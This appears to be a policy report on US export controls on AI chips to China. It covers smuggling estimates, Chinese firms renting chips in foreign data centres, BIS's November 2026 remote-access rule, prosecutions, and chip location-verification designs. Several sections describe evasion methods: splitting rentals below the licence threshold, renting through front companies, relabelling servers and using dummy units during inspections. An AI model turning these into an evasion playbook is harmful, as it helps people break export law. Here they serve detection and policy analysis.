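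The three simulations give fairly similar results, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk, a China-focused newsletter, started from CNAS's estimate, and Epoch AI took many of its assumptions about sellers from CNAS. Epoch AI's central figure is higher than ChinaTalk's partly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips were Blackwells. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also measures compute in H100-equivalents, so the difference does not come from the unit.

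Epoch AI's range is probably too narrow. Epoch AI averages random draws from its two methods, and the resulting lower end of 290,000 is above that of either method alone (180,000 and 230,000). That is reasonable if the methods' errors are unrelated, but both rely on several of the same news reports. Epoch AI also gives the upper end of its detection rate as 80 per cent in one place and 60 per cent in another.

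Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket". That is defensible by global standards, since 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power, but they are a much larger share of China's.

### Does restricting the weaker chip increase smuggling?

If buyers treat a weak legal chip and a strong smuggled one as substitutes, banning the legal chip will raise demand for the smuggled one. Whether they do depends on what they want the chip for. In July 2025 a smuggled B200 cost about $57,000, including its share of the server. An H20 had cost $12,000 to $15,000 for the chip alone. Based on the chips' rated speeds, the H20 provided about twice as much memory bandwidth per dollar, while the B200 provided more than three times as much 8-bit arithmetic per dollar.

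Companies running finished models would therefore have preferred the H20 while they could get it, but companies training large models had reason to buy smuggled chips even while the H20 was legal. Once the H20 was unavailable, a smuggled B200 offered about as much bandwidth per dollar as Huawei's 910C, so some companies running finished models may have switched to smuggled B200s.

There is some historical support for the idea that smuggling stays low when buyers can get a good chip legally. The best guess in CNAS (2023) was that only hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would reach China that year. Chinese companies could still buy the H800, which matched the H100's arithmetic speed, until it was banned that October. In *Written Testimony* to a House committee in 2025, Allen reported that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, but that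 industry sources described large H100 smuggling operations by early 2024. CNAS's estimate for 2024 is at least several dozen times its guess for 2023.

The ban on the H800 probably contributed to the increase, but nobody can say how much, because other things changed at the same time. Nvidia made far more H100s in 2024, demand for AI was rising everywhere, smugglers had had time to organise, and journalists began to look harder for smuggling.

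The H20 is the better evidence for separate groups of buyers. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Nvidia legally delivered roughly a million chips to China in 2024, while smugglers brought in tens of thousands. CNAS's smuggling estimate is higher, but it also shows that a large legal supply of H20s did not end the trade in stronger chips.

Known buyers of smuggled chips also tend to need something the H20 could not provide. The Information reported that DeepSeek had used thousands of smuggled chips to build a new model, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). Nvidia called the reported smuggling far-fetched. On a much smaller scale, C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, as small parts of larger contracts.

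It is unclear whether the H20 ban of April 2025 increased smuggling. The Financial Times counted $1 billion of smuggled chip sales in the three months after the ban but has no matching count for the three months before, so the figure doesn't show whether sales rose. Nvidia's B200 was becoming widely available at the time, so smugglers would have sold more Blackwell chips even without the ban. The B200's price in China fell between May and July, which suggests that supply was growing faster than demand. Buyers also still had stockpiled H20s, which would have delayed any switch to smuggled chips.

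Epoch AI notes that demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall when the US allowed H20 sales again in July. This supports the idea that buyers substitute legal H20s for smuggled chips, but Epoch AI could not tell whether demand for smuggled chips rose again after China blocked the H20.

The legalisation of the H200 is even weaker evidence on this question, because the first shipments were small and tightly controlled (Fadilpasic, *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch*, 2026). H200 servers kept getting more expensive, so US permission with so few deliveries evidently did not relieve the shortage.

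Suppose, for a rough calculation, that the H20 ban caused the smuggling of all 24,000 chips in the Financial Times count. Together, those chips had about 15 per cent of the memory bandwidth of a normal quarter's H20s, but slightly more arithmetic performance. The ban's true effect was probably much smaller, because many of the buyers would have wanted Blackwell chips anyway. However, the count is incomplete, so these figures are not a strict upper limit.

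Smuggling would therefore probably replace only a small part of the bandwidth lost by banning an inference chip like the H20. The risk that smuggling would replace the lost supply is greater with a chip like the H800 or H200, if Chinese companies can buy it in quantity, because its customers would otherwise pay smugglers for chips to train on.

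## Accounting for chips rented in other countries

A Chinese company that can't import a chip may be able to rent one abroad. It signs a contract with a data-centre operator in Malaysia, for example, sends its data and code over the internet, and downloads the trained model. The chips stay in Malaysia and belong to the operator. If there is too much data to send, engineers can carry it. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Kuala Lumpur with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers.

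### Why controls on shipment did not cover renting

US export rules apply to the movement of goods, software and technology. In January 2009 and again in 2014, BIS advised that a company providing computing capacity over a network was not exporting anything, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The operator of a foreign data centre could therefore serve a Chinese customer without a licence, even using chips that nobody could have shipped to China.

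Chinese companies used this gap early. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlyTek, a Chinese speech-recognition company, rented access to Nvidia's A100 through third parties.

The licence requirement that BIS introduced in November 2023 covered chips delivered abroad to Chinese-owned companies, including Chinese cloud providers. But it depended on who received the chips, so a Malaysian-owned operator could buy them and rent them to a Chinese company that was not allowed to own them.

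For a year, exporters were unsure whether even the ownership requirement still applied. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved it to another part of the regulations in January 2025, and in May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it would not enforce that rule. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, issued on 31 May 2026, confirmed that the ownership requirement was still in force. The guidance let genuine data-centre operators keep using the chips they already had. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that it was unclear how many chips had been exported in the meantime.

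On 12 January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would regulate the rental itself by giving BIS authority over foreigners' use of controlled chips through the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. In November, without that law, BIS regulated the supply of chips to data centres that rent to Chinese companies.

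### How much Chinese companies rent

BIS did not estimate how much computing power was involved when it announced the November rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). Press reports and official accusations give some idea of the scale:

- **Indonesia:** The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips bought by an Indonesian telecoms company.
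- **Japan:** The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Tencent was using a large share of some 15,000 Blackwell chips run by Datasection, a Japanese company.
- **Malaysia:** The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).
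- **Thailand:** Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in July 2026 that Moonshot had used GB300s there, probably to train its models, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

Kratsios also said that Moonshot had acquired servers containing GB300s and had broken US export rules. Delivering the servers to Moonshot anywhere in the world would have required a licence, but according to Wiley's account of the law, renting them from a foreign operator was still allowed.

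Adding up these cases doesn't give a national total, because reporters find only some of the contracts and often don't learn the number of chips. An analyst could instead multiply the number of chips installed in each country by the share that Chinese-owned companies rent. At $300,000 to $550,000 per eight-chip server, for example, Malaysia's GPU imports in the first four months of 2025 would come to between 94,000 and 172,000 chips. The Chinese share is harder to find than the number of chips, because operators rarely name their tenants and a tenant may rent through an intermediary.

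Rented chips should be counted by who uses them, rather than where they are. An analyst who also counts smuggled chips has to avoid double counting, because a foreign cloud company may rent out some of its chips and send others to China. Double counting is also a risk with the H200s that ByteDance and Tencent have to keep outside the mainland, since the two companies own them but use them remotely.

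### What renting does to demand for a downgraded chip

A customer who rents chips abroad gets the full version, so a downgraded chip has to compete with it on price. The Business Times put the cost of renting a B300 at $7.19 an hour in late November 2026, or about $63,000 a year.

A buyer would need about sixteen H20s to match one B300's speed at 8-bit arithmetic. At 2025 prices they would cost $190,000 to $240,000, or three to four years' rent on a B300. But two H20s match the B300's memory bandwidth, at a cost of $24,000 to $30,000, or less than six months' rent. The H20 buyer also pays for servers, electricity and a building, which the rent usually includes. Renting therefore removed most of the reason to buy H20s for training, but much less of the reason to buy them for inference.

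Inference is also harder to move abroad than training, because a service for Chinese users has to respond quickly and comply with Chinese rules on sending personal data out of the country.

The H200 competes better with rented chips. About 2.4 H200s match one B300 in 8-bit arithmetic, and at $25,000 to $35,000 each, buying that many costs about as much as renting a B300 for 12 to 16 months. At the mainland price in October 2026, they would cost more than four years' rent. When a permitted chip is scarce or expensive, orders may be weak because Chinese companies are renting instead, and an analyst should check for this before concluding that they no longer need chips.

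Renting saved even more compared with buying smuggled chips. In late November, a smuggled B300 in Shenzhen cost as much as six or seven years' rent. Companies that paid such prices presumably could not rent, needed the chips at home, or expected to lose access to chips abroad.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* has two main parts, one based on how a data centre uses its chips and the other on which country it is in. BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the document. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the think tank CFR who had never seen a BIS rule written outside BIS.

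#### The "knowledge" test

A supplier needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that its chips will go to a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing power to a company that is headquartered in China or has a Chinese ultimate parent. The same applies to companies from Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule applies wherever the data centre is, and whether the customer has direct access or goes through an intermediary.

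Under US export regulations, knowing something includes being aware of a high probability that it is true or will happen. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can infer knowledge if a supplier disregarded facts it had or avoided finding them out. BIS also requires chip exporters and data centres to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. A supplier therefore risks liability if it asks no questions, but has a defence if it investigates properly and is deceived.

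The requirement also applies if a data centre starts providing that much computing power to Chinese companies after delivery. Its owner or operator then needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original sale. BIS can require this because its regulations treat a change in how someone uses an item as a transfer. According to Morrison Foerster, the usual exemption for foreign products with a small amount of US content does not apply.

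#### The threshold in chips

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, which is the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the threshold.

| Chip | TPP of each chip | Most chips without a licence | In complete systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 | 300 eight-chip servers |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 | 94 eight-chip servers |
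| B200 | about 36,000 | 333 | 41 eight-chip servers |
| B300 | about 56,000 | 214 | 26 eight-chip servers |

INF Tech's reported 2,300 chips would be about seven times the threshold, and the 15,000 chips in Japan about 45 times.

The threshold is low for training but fairly generous for other work. A training run of 10²⁵ operations would take 10,000 H200s about a month and 757 H200s just over a year. Those 757 chips would be enough for many experiments, for adapting an existing model, or for a sizeable inference service.

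TPP also makes the threshold stricter for newer chips, because a B300's score depends on 4-bit arithmetic. A tenant that stays below the threshold gets about 50 per cent more 8-bit arithmetic from H200s than from B300s, and about twice the memory bandwidth.

The rescinded AI Diffusion Rule had an exception for small orders of up to 26,900,000 TPP a year per recipient, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). That is about 1,700 H100s, more than twice the new threshold. The two limits aren't strictly comparable, because the old one applied to a year's deliveries and the new one applies to the capacity a data centre provides at any one time.

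Summaries of the rule differ on whose use counts. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as applying to computing power for Chinese "companies", while Wiley describes it as applying to computing power for "an entity". If a data centre has ten unrelated Chinese tenants with 500 H200s each, they are well over the threshold when counted together, but each is under it when counted separately. An operator in this position would be safer asking BIS before counting tenants separately.

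#### Linked data centres

The rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers", so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a tenant's chips among them. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Many cloud companies run all their sites this way, and the firm suggests that they consider separating the capacity that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

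#### The 90 days for existing services

A data centre already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if it wants to continue. As BIS has worded the rule, an application still pending on that date does not meet the requirement, so operators also depend on how quickly officials process applications.

The stated consequence of missing the deadline is "future export restrictions". These would matter much more to an operator that needs new chips than to one that plans to run its existing chips until they wear out.

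BIS will review applications case by case, so officials can approve large rentals. The rule's effect will depend on how many they approve.

#### Exemptions

Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social media company shows its users, do not need a licence. BIS says they do not pose the same security threat. ByteDance and Alibaba run such systems on a large scale. These systems use the same chips that train language models, so BIS has to rely on the operator to know what its tenant is running.

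The control also appears to leave out the H20, because it applies only to chips on the control list. So Chinese companies could still rent H20s abroad for inference. Nvidia sold some H20s to a customer outside China in 2025.

#### The five countries

Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. The Bureau of Industry and Security says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

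Chips for companies headquartered in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, are exempt from this requirement if the supplier files reports, which Stan says are monthly. The exemption does not cover the control on renting. For example, a supplier could ship 10,000 B300s to an American cloud company in Johor without a licence for Malaysia, but it would need a licence if it knew that the company would rent 1,000 of them to ByteDance.

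Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the US export control system.

#### Chip factories

The rule also affects Chinese companies that design their own chips and have them made abroad. Factories and packaging companies already had to presume that an advanced logic chip was a controlled AI chip unless evidence showed otherwise. BIS now allows fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the designer, or its parent company, is in a country to which AI chip exports need a licence. This makes it harder for a Chinese designer to order AI chips through a company in Singapore, for example.

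### The case for the rule and the objections to it

BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls". If the aim is to limit Chinese developers' computing power, it makes little sense to bar them from buying 10,000 chips but let them rent the same chips in Johor. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* described remote access as "a path of least resistance" for companies trying to get around shipment limits. According to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Representative Moolenaar welcomed the rule as closing loopholes that China had used for years.

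The best argument for allowing some rentals is that access to a rented chip is easier to revoke. An operator in Johor can close a tenant's account the same day, while the United States can't recall an H200 from Beijing. Operators can also record how much computing a tenant uses. Case-by-case review lets BIS keep these advantages by licensing some rentals on the condition that operators report on those rentals.

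Data-centre operators have a good argument that the rule is unfair to them. Many signed long contracts and borrowed money to buy chips when BIS's published view was that renting them out was not an export. Morrison Foerster says the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments. If BIS treats past rentals as violations, operators could face penalties for services they had reason to think were lawful. They also had no chance to comment before the rule took effect, although BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

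Operators will also struggle to trace who owns their customers. A customer may be a new company in Singapore with investors in the Cayman Islands, and an operator has fewer means than a government to find out who controls it. Large cloud companies can afford staff to investigate, but a small operator may refuse any customer with a Chinese connection.

For the five host countries, the main objection is that the new rule treats local operators worse than American ones. A Malaysian operator that wants 100 H200s for local hospitals has to wait for a licence, while an American competitor there needs only its supplier's reports. Over time, this could give American companies control of much of the host country's AI computing. The AI Diffusion Rule drew protests from US partners and allies as well as industry, and the new rule revives part of its approach for these five countries.

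The Business Times reported that data centres in Asia were sounding out American clients to replace Chinese demand, and that Malaysia planned to alert its data centres to companies on US blacklists. The rent for a B300 had fallen 7 per cent since the end of October. That is a small drop, but existing Chinese tenants can stay until February, so it is too early to tell how easily operators will replace them.

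A broader objection is that controls on remote access may hold back American companies too. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* raised this about earlier bills in Congress. The objection applies less to the November rule, which exempts American companies from the country requirement, but those companies may still lose Chinese customers at their foreign data centres.

### The effect on Chinese developers

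Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects this interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, people familiar with the matter told The Business Times. If computing power alone determined the interval, a doubling would mean Moonshot gets about half its computing power abroad. The true share could be higher or lower, because each new model may need more computing power than the last and engineers also need time to design it.

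The forecast assumes a complete loss of access, which is worse than the rule requires. Moonshot could still rent up to 757 H200s without a licence, apply for permission to rent more, or move some work to Chinese chips. The sources are also anonymous, and a company in Moonshot's position may want Beijing to let in more H200s. The forecast is probably an upper estimate of the delay, though a plausible one for a start-up that relies on Nvidia chips for training.

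The case of Z.AI, another Chinese developer, shows how hard it will be to isolate the rule's effect. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. The release was already delayed before the rule took effect, and one of the sources partly blamed American companies' safeguards against distillation (training a model on the answers of a more capable one). The same person said the rule could now push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

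Larger companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have more ways to adapt. They can pay for legal advice, apply for licences and divide their work between countries, and the recommender exemption may protect some of what they already run abroad. The rule should also make them more willing to pay for H200s in China, because renting better chips abroad has become harder.

### Signs that the rule is failing

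The simplest way to evade the rule is to split a large rental into amounts below the threshold. A company that rented 757 H200s from each of fourteen unrelated operators would have more than 10,000 chips without a licence. It could use them for inference or separate experiments, but it would struggle to train one large model on them because the connections between distant sites are slow. If it linked the sites closely enough to do so, BIS could argue that they had become linked data centres.

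If customers split their rentals to stay under the licence threshold, there would be a cluster of contracts just below it, such as for 94 servers of H200s or 26 servers of B300s. BIS may not see these contracts, since they need no licence. To find them, it would have to ask operators for their contracts or compare customer lists across several operators.

A company can also conceal its use of chips by renting them through other companies. Warning signs include a newly formed company that rents thousands of chips, pays in advance and has no products, or several tenants that share an address, a funder or a group of engineers. Claims to the recommender exemption also need checking. Recommender systems serve users around the clock, so a tenant that runs thousands of chips at full load for two months and then stops is more likely to be training a language model.

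Chinese demand may also move to countries where ordinary purchases need no licence. The control on renting applies there too, but only if the supplier knows about the Chinese customer. If imports of AI chips fall in Malaysia and rise sharply in a country with few AI companies, a likely explanation is that Chinese companies are renting chips there, though new American data centres could produce the same pattern.

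Chinese developers' release dates will be a slower test. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and on its usual schedule it would release another major model in January 2027. That is before the 90 days are over, so the model after it will be more informative. If that later model arrives on time and is much larger, Moonshot has probably kept its access to chips abroad or found a substitute. Telling whether it evaded the rule or obtained permission would then require BIS's licensing records.

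## Enforcing the restriction

An Nvidia chip usually passes through a server builder, a distributor and a freight company before it reaches a data centre. Each of them can check where the chip is going, and so can customs officers, BIS inspectors and the data centre's operator. In the cases prosecutors have brought so far, smugglers allegedly deceived some of these people and recruited others.

### From the factory to the data centre

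Nvidia knows which company it sold each chip to, and it can refuse customers, visit their sites and withhold repairs. But it often sells to resellers, so it depends on what they report. After the congressional hearings of early December 2026, Nvidia delayed its quarterly filing while it examined possible export violations, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026).

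Supermicro, the Californian server builder whose co-founder is among the accused, deals with buyers more directly and says it stopped doing business with Megaspeed in February 2025. Blocking a customer by name does little if the customer can order through someone else. Prosecutors allege that Shuwei Shao, a Chinese businessman, used his own companies to hide that orders were for Megaspeed and buyers in China.

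A distributor is supposed to find out who will use the servers, but its checks are worthless if it is smuggling them itself. In both of the Los Angeles cases described below, the accused ran small companies that bought and exported the chips themselves, so their suppliers were the last people who could ask why a new company needed so many chips.

Customs officers see the crates and the paperwork. Prosecutors say that one exporter labelled restricted chips as unrestricted, and that a Houston warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with those of a non-existent brand, "SANDKYAN", according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Officers can open crates, but until November 2026 they had little reason to open those declared for Malaysia or Singapore, because ordinary buyers there needed no licence. Taiwanese prosecutors are also pursuing smugglers,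 and in August 2026 they indicted nine people, alleging that 74 of 130 B300 servers had ended up in China.

After delivery, BIS can send an officer to do an end-use check, a visit to confirm that the goods are where the exporter said they would be. The Supermicro case shows how such a visit can fail. In August 2025 the company's own compliance team counted 2,107 servers at a buyer's site, but prosecutors allege that these were dummies and that the real ones had already gone to China. Prosecutors also cite a recording from 18 December 2025, the day before a Commerce Department inspection. They say it shows Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker, and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers, and that Sun then answered the inspectors' questions while posing as a law firm's assistant.

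Both visits apparently relied on counting boxes and reading labels. Inspectors could detect dummies by switching on a random sample of servers and having each chip sign a fresh message with the secret key stored inside it, which Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can do. This takes longer than reading labels, but a sample of a few dozen servers would expose a room full of dummies.

The data centre's operator knows more than anyone else about what is in the racks and who is using it. The operator is therefore the best source of information unless it is dishonest, in which case it can mislead everyone else.

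### BIS's staff, budget and penalties

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had $235 million for the 2026 financial year and has asked Congress for $450 million for 2027, according to the legal website Mondaq. Enforcement accounts for $122 million of the current budget and would get $301 million under the request, according to the law firm Torres Trade Law. The enforcement budget has to cover every kind of controlled good, and the servers in the Supermicro case alone are worth about twenty times its current size.

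BIS had 585 funded positions in 2024, up from 403 in 2013, according to GAO, which audits the government for Congress. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan. The 2027 request is for 1,077 positions. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg gives this figure as the total, which is much more plausible than Mondaq's description of all 1,077 as new. The listed additions come to 425, including 290 enforcement agents and 40 officers abroad, so BIS probably has about 650 positions now.

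Few of those people work near the chips. Under Secretary Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that BIS had 12 export control officers abroad and wanted 30 (Axios, 2025). A former senior BIS agent told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that most US field offices have about 10 to 12 agents.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed more than 1,000 end-use checks a year in the early 2020s, across all controlled goods. There is no public count for AI chips alone. BIS calls the checks a critical element of its work in its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). The annual total is a poor measure of how well BIS polices AI chips, since one check may cover a single machine tool and the next a hall with thousands of servers.

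Under the Export Control Reform Act, a person who deliberately breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation. Without proving intent, BIS can impose a civil penalty of up to about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also bar a company from exporting, which could be worse for a server maker than any fine.

In February 2026, David Peters, who heads export enforcement at BIS, pointed to recent multimillion-dollar fines against Cadence, Exyte and Applied Materials, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls* (2026). Those companies provide design software, factory construction and chipmaking equipment, respectively. In AI chip cases, the government has instead relied mainly on criminal charges against individuals and small companies.

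### The main prosecutions

In August 2025, federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, both 28, with exporting AI chips worth tens of millions of dollars to China without a licence. Their company, ALX Solutions, opened shortly after the October 2022 rule. According to the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, ALX sent at least 21 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, but those companies never paid for them. The money came from Hong Kong and mainland China, including a single payment of $1 million in January 2024. This is almost certainly the case in which a Chinese national living in Southern California pleaded guilty in January 2026 to conspiracy over chip exports of the same value, as reported in *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China* (Clough, 2026).

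The Earthmade Computer case is larger. On 1 October 2026, agents arrested the company's owner, Greg Lui, for allegedly smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). An FBI official alleged that Lui had sold them to the Chinese government. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reported that two Malaysian shipping companies paid Earthmade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. In one alleged deal, Lui bought 27 servers for $7.6 million and sent them to Kuala Lumpur, and an accomplice later told a Malaysian official that they had gone to a buyer in China. Lui faces up to 20 years in prison on each of two conspiracy counts and up to 10 for smuggling.

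The largest case concerns $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, former Supermicro sales manager Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, and Supermicro contractor Sun. Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026).

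On 8 December prosecutors added Shao to the case and tied it to Megaspeed for the first time. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that Shao and the others diverted servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, some of whom had ties to the Chinese military. One of Shao's companies allegedly develops parts for Chinese missiles and radar, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, while Chang and Shao are fugitives.

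Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, Supermicro or Nvidia. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Supermicro blames "three rogue individuals". A few days before the new indictment, Jensen Huang told Congress that he had seen no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed. The charges are unproven, but Sun has agreed to testify if prosecutors ask, so a trial could test the claims about Megaspeed in detail.

Two other cases have already produced guilty pleas. In Houston, investigators seized more than $50 million worth of chips, and a local company and its owner pleaded guilty, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. In Florida, a man admitted using a fake real estate office in a $4 million scheme, according to Axelbank's *Man pleads guilty in $4 million Tampa scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips* (2026).

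Government policy has complicated the Houston case. The judge had ordered prosecutors to hand over White House records on the deal that let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia chips. The defence presumably wanted to question whether the chips were a grave threat, given that the President was willing to allow their sale. The judge withdrew the order in June 2026 and delayed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026).

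### How long the diversions ran

| Case | Alleged conduct | First charges | Time from start to charges | Alleged value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALX Solutions | October 2022 to July 2025 | August 2025 | 2 years 10 months | Tens of millions of dollars |
| Supermicro servers | From about October 2023 | March 2026 | 2 years 5 months | Over $2.5 billion |
| Earthmade Computer | 2023 to 2024 | September 2026 | Between 2 years 9 months and 3 years 9 months | Over $300 million |

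In those two years and five months, buyers could use 10,000 smuggled H200s to complete 29 training runs of 10²⁵ operations each. Even when a prosecution succeeds, the authorities rarely recover the chips.

Some of the delay is time spent building a case after investigators have noticed a scheme. The Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, and the Justice Department says its own investigation ran for more than a year. Kessler has said that investigators have more cases and leads than they can handle. These are only the schemes that investigators found, so they are not evidence of how long the others have been running.

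Heavier fines would not deter smugglers at recent prices. In October 2026 an eight-chip B300 server cost about $550,000 in the United States and $2.54 million in Shenzhen. If BIS used the American price as the value of the transaction, the maximum civil penalty would be $1.1 million per server. A smuggler who kept the whole price difference would still make nearly $900,000 per server, even if BIS fined every shipment. In practice middlemen share the profit and courts can confiscate the proceeds, but deterrence has to come mainly from the risk of prison.

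That risk is real for someone like Liaw or Lui, who lives in the United States, but much smaller for Shao, who can stay in China. Prosecutions therefore probably frighten American executives and resellers more than they frighten the buyers. This still helps enforcement, because smugglers need someone to order the servers. On 30 November, Nvidia announced a new compliance officer who would report to Huang and the board, according to EconoTimes.

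Prosecutors have also relied heavily on careless messages, which future smugglers may avoid writing. In another case, which led to an arrest in March 2026, the Justice Department alleges that a Hong Kong man wrote to a partner "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA" and added that nobody could use their conversation as evidence.

Peters has supported extending the time limit for bringing export cases from five years to ten, according to Mondaq. This would let prosecutors charge older violations, but it would also reduce the pressure to finish investigations quickly. Hiring more agents would deter smuggling more than a longer time limit would, because a smuggler who expects charges within a year has less time to profit.

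### Checking location by signal delay

A chip could report its own location, but its owner could make it report a false one. Signal delay offers a way to check that doesn't depend on the owner's honesty. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

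Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second. If a chip's reply reaches a server 10 milliseconds after the server sends a request, the signal has covered at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. Radio signals travel about 50 per cent faster than light in fibre, so a verifier who suspects that the chip's owner is cheating with radio links should allow 1,500 km.

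A fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is near the server, because the owner can delay the signal but can't speed it up. Every data centre in mainland China is more than 1,500 km from Singapore, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore rules out the mainland. The same reply to a server in Taipei would not, because Shanghai is only about 700 km away. The verifier therefore has to place its servers far enough from the mainland for a fast reply to rule it out.

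A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may have moved or the network may be congested. The verifier can deal with ordinary congestion by sending a hundred requests and keeping the fastest reply. If a chip never replies, it could be in China, in a warehouse or behind a firewall that blocks outside connections, so someone has to visit the site.

The verifier also has to decide how slow a reply can be before it counts as a failure. Rajaraman and colleagues note that each extra millisecond of tolerance lets a cheating owner move the chip about 100 km further away undetected. Suppose a chip at an approved site could answer in 3 milliseconds, but the verifier accepts replies of up to 13 milliseconds because the network is unreliable. The owner could then move the chip about 1,000 km further away and still pass.

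Even a perfect location check shows only where the chip's key is. If someone extracts the key, another device can respond in the chip's place. The check also doesn't show who is using the chip, so a chip in Johor passes whether its user is a Malaysian hospital or ByteDance.

The check is also weaker when the restricted chip was once legal to sell. Many H20s entered China lawfully before the ban, so locating one in Shenzhen is not evidence of a crime. To tell a lawful H20 from a smuggled one, officials would need a list of the serial numbers exported before the ban. That list would be far easier to compile while the chip was still on sale.

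Support for these checks is limited. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built a location check based partly on signal delay. Nvidia planned to offer it first on Blackwell chips, which have better features for verifying a chip's identity than earlier ones, and was looking at options for Hopper and older chips. Customers choose whether to install the software, and Rajaraman and colleagues note that operators can disable or remove Nvidia's monitoring software after installing it. An optional check therefore mainly helps honest operators prove that they are following the rules. To catch smugglers, Nvidia or BIS would have to treat a missing reply as a reason to investigate.

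### Authorisation over a mobile network, and other hardware

Rajaraman and colleagues, engineers at Texas A&M University, propose a design called 5G CATS that would stop a chip from working if it left an approved site. The design puts a mobile-network radio and a circuit that can block computation inside the chip's package. A licensed phone company runs a small 5G cell at each approved data centre. Each time the chip passes a timing check through that cell, it receives short-lived permission to keep computing. If the permission expires, the chip pauses until it passes another check.

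Unlike checks across the internet, the design keeps replies off the owner's computer, whose software adds unpredictable delays, and lets the verifier compare the chip's answer with the phone company's record of which cell the chip is using. In simulations, honest reply times varied by 2.6 milliseconds. The system rejected every reply that came through a fibre link of 300 km or more, while ordinary 5G could do so only for links of 2,000 km or more.

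An earlier design, which sent its signals over power lines, destroyed the chip's key after a failed check. Rajaraman and colleagues dropped that feature because about one legitimate reply in a thousand arrives too late, so a compliant chip would eventually disable itself. In their version, a late reply causes a pause, and the verifier flags a chip only after nine failures in a thousand checks.

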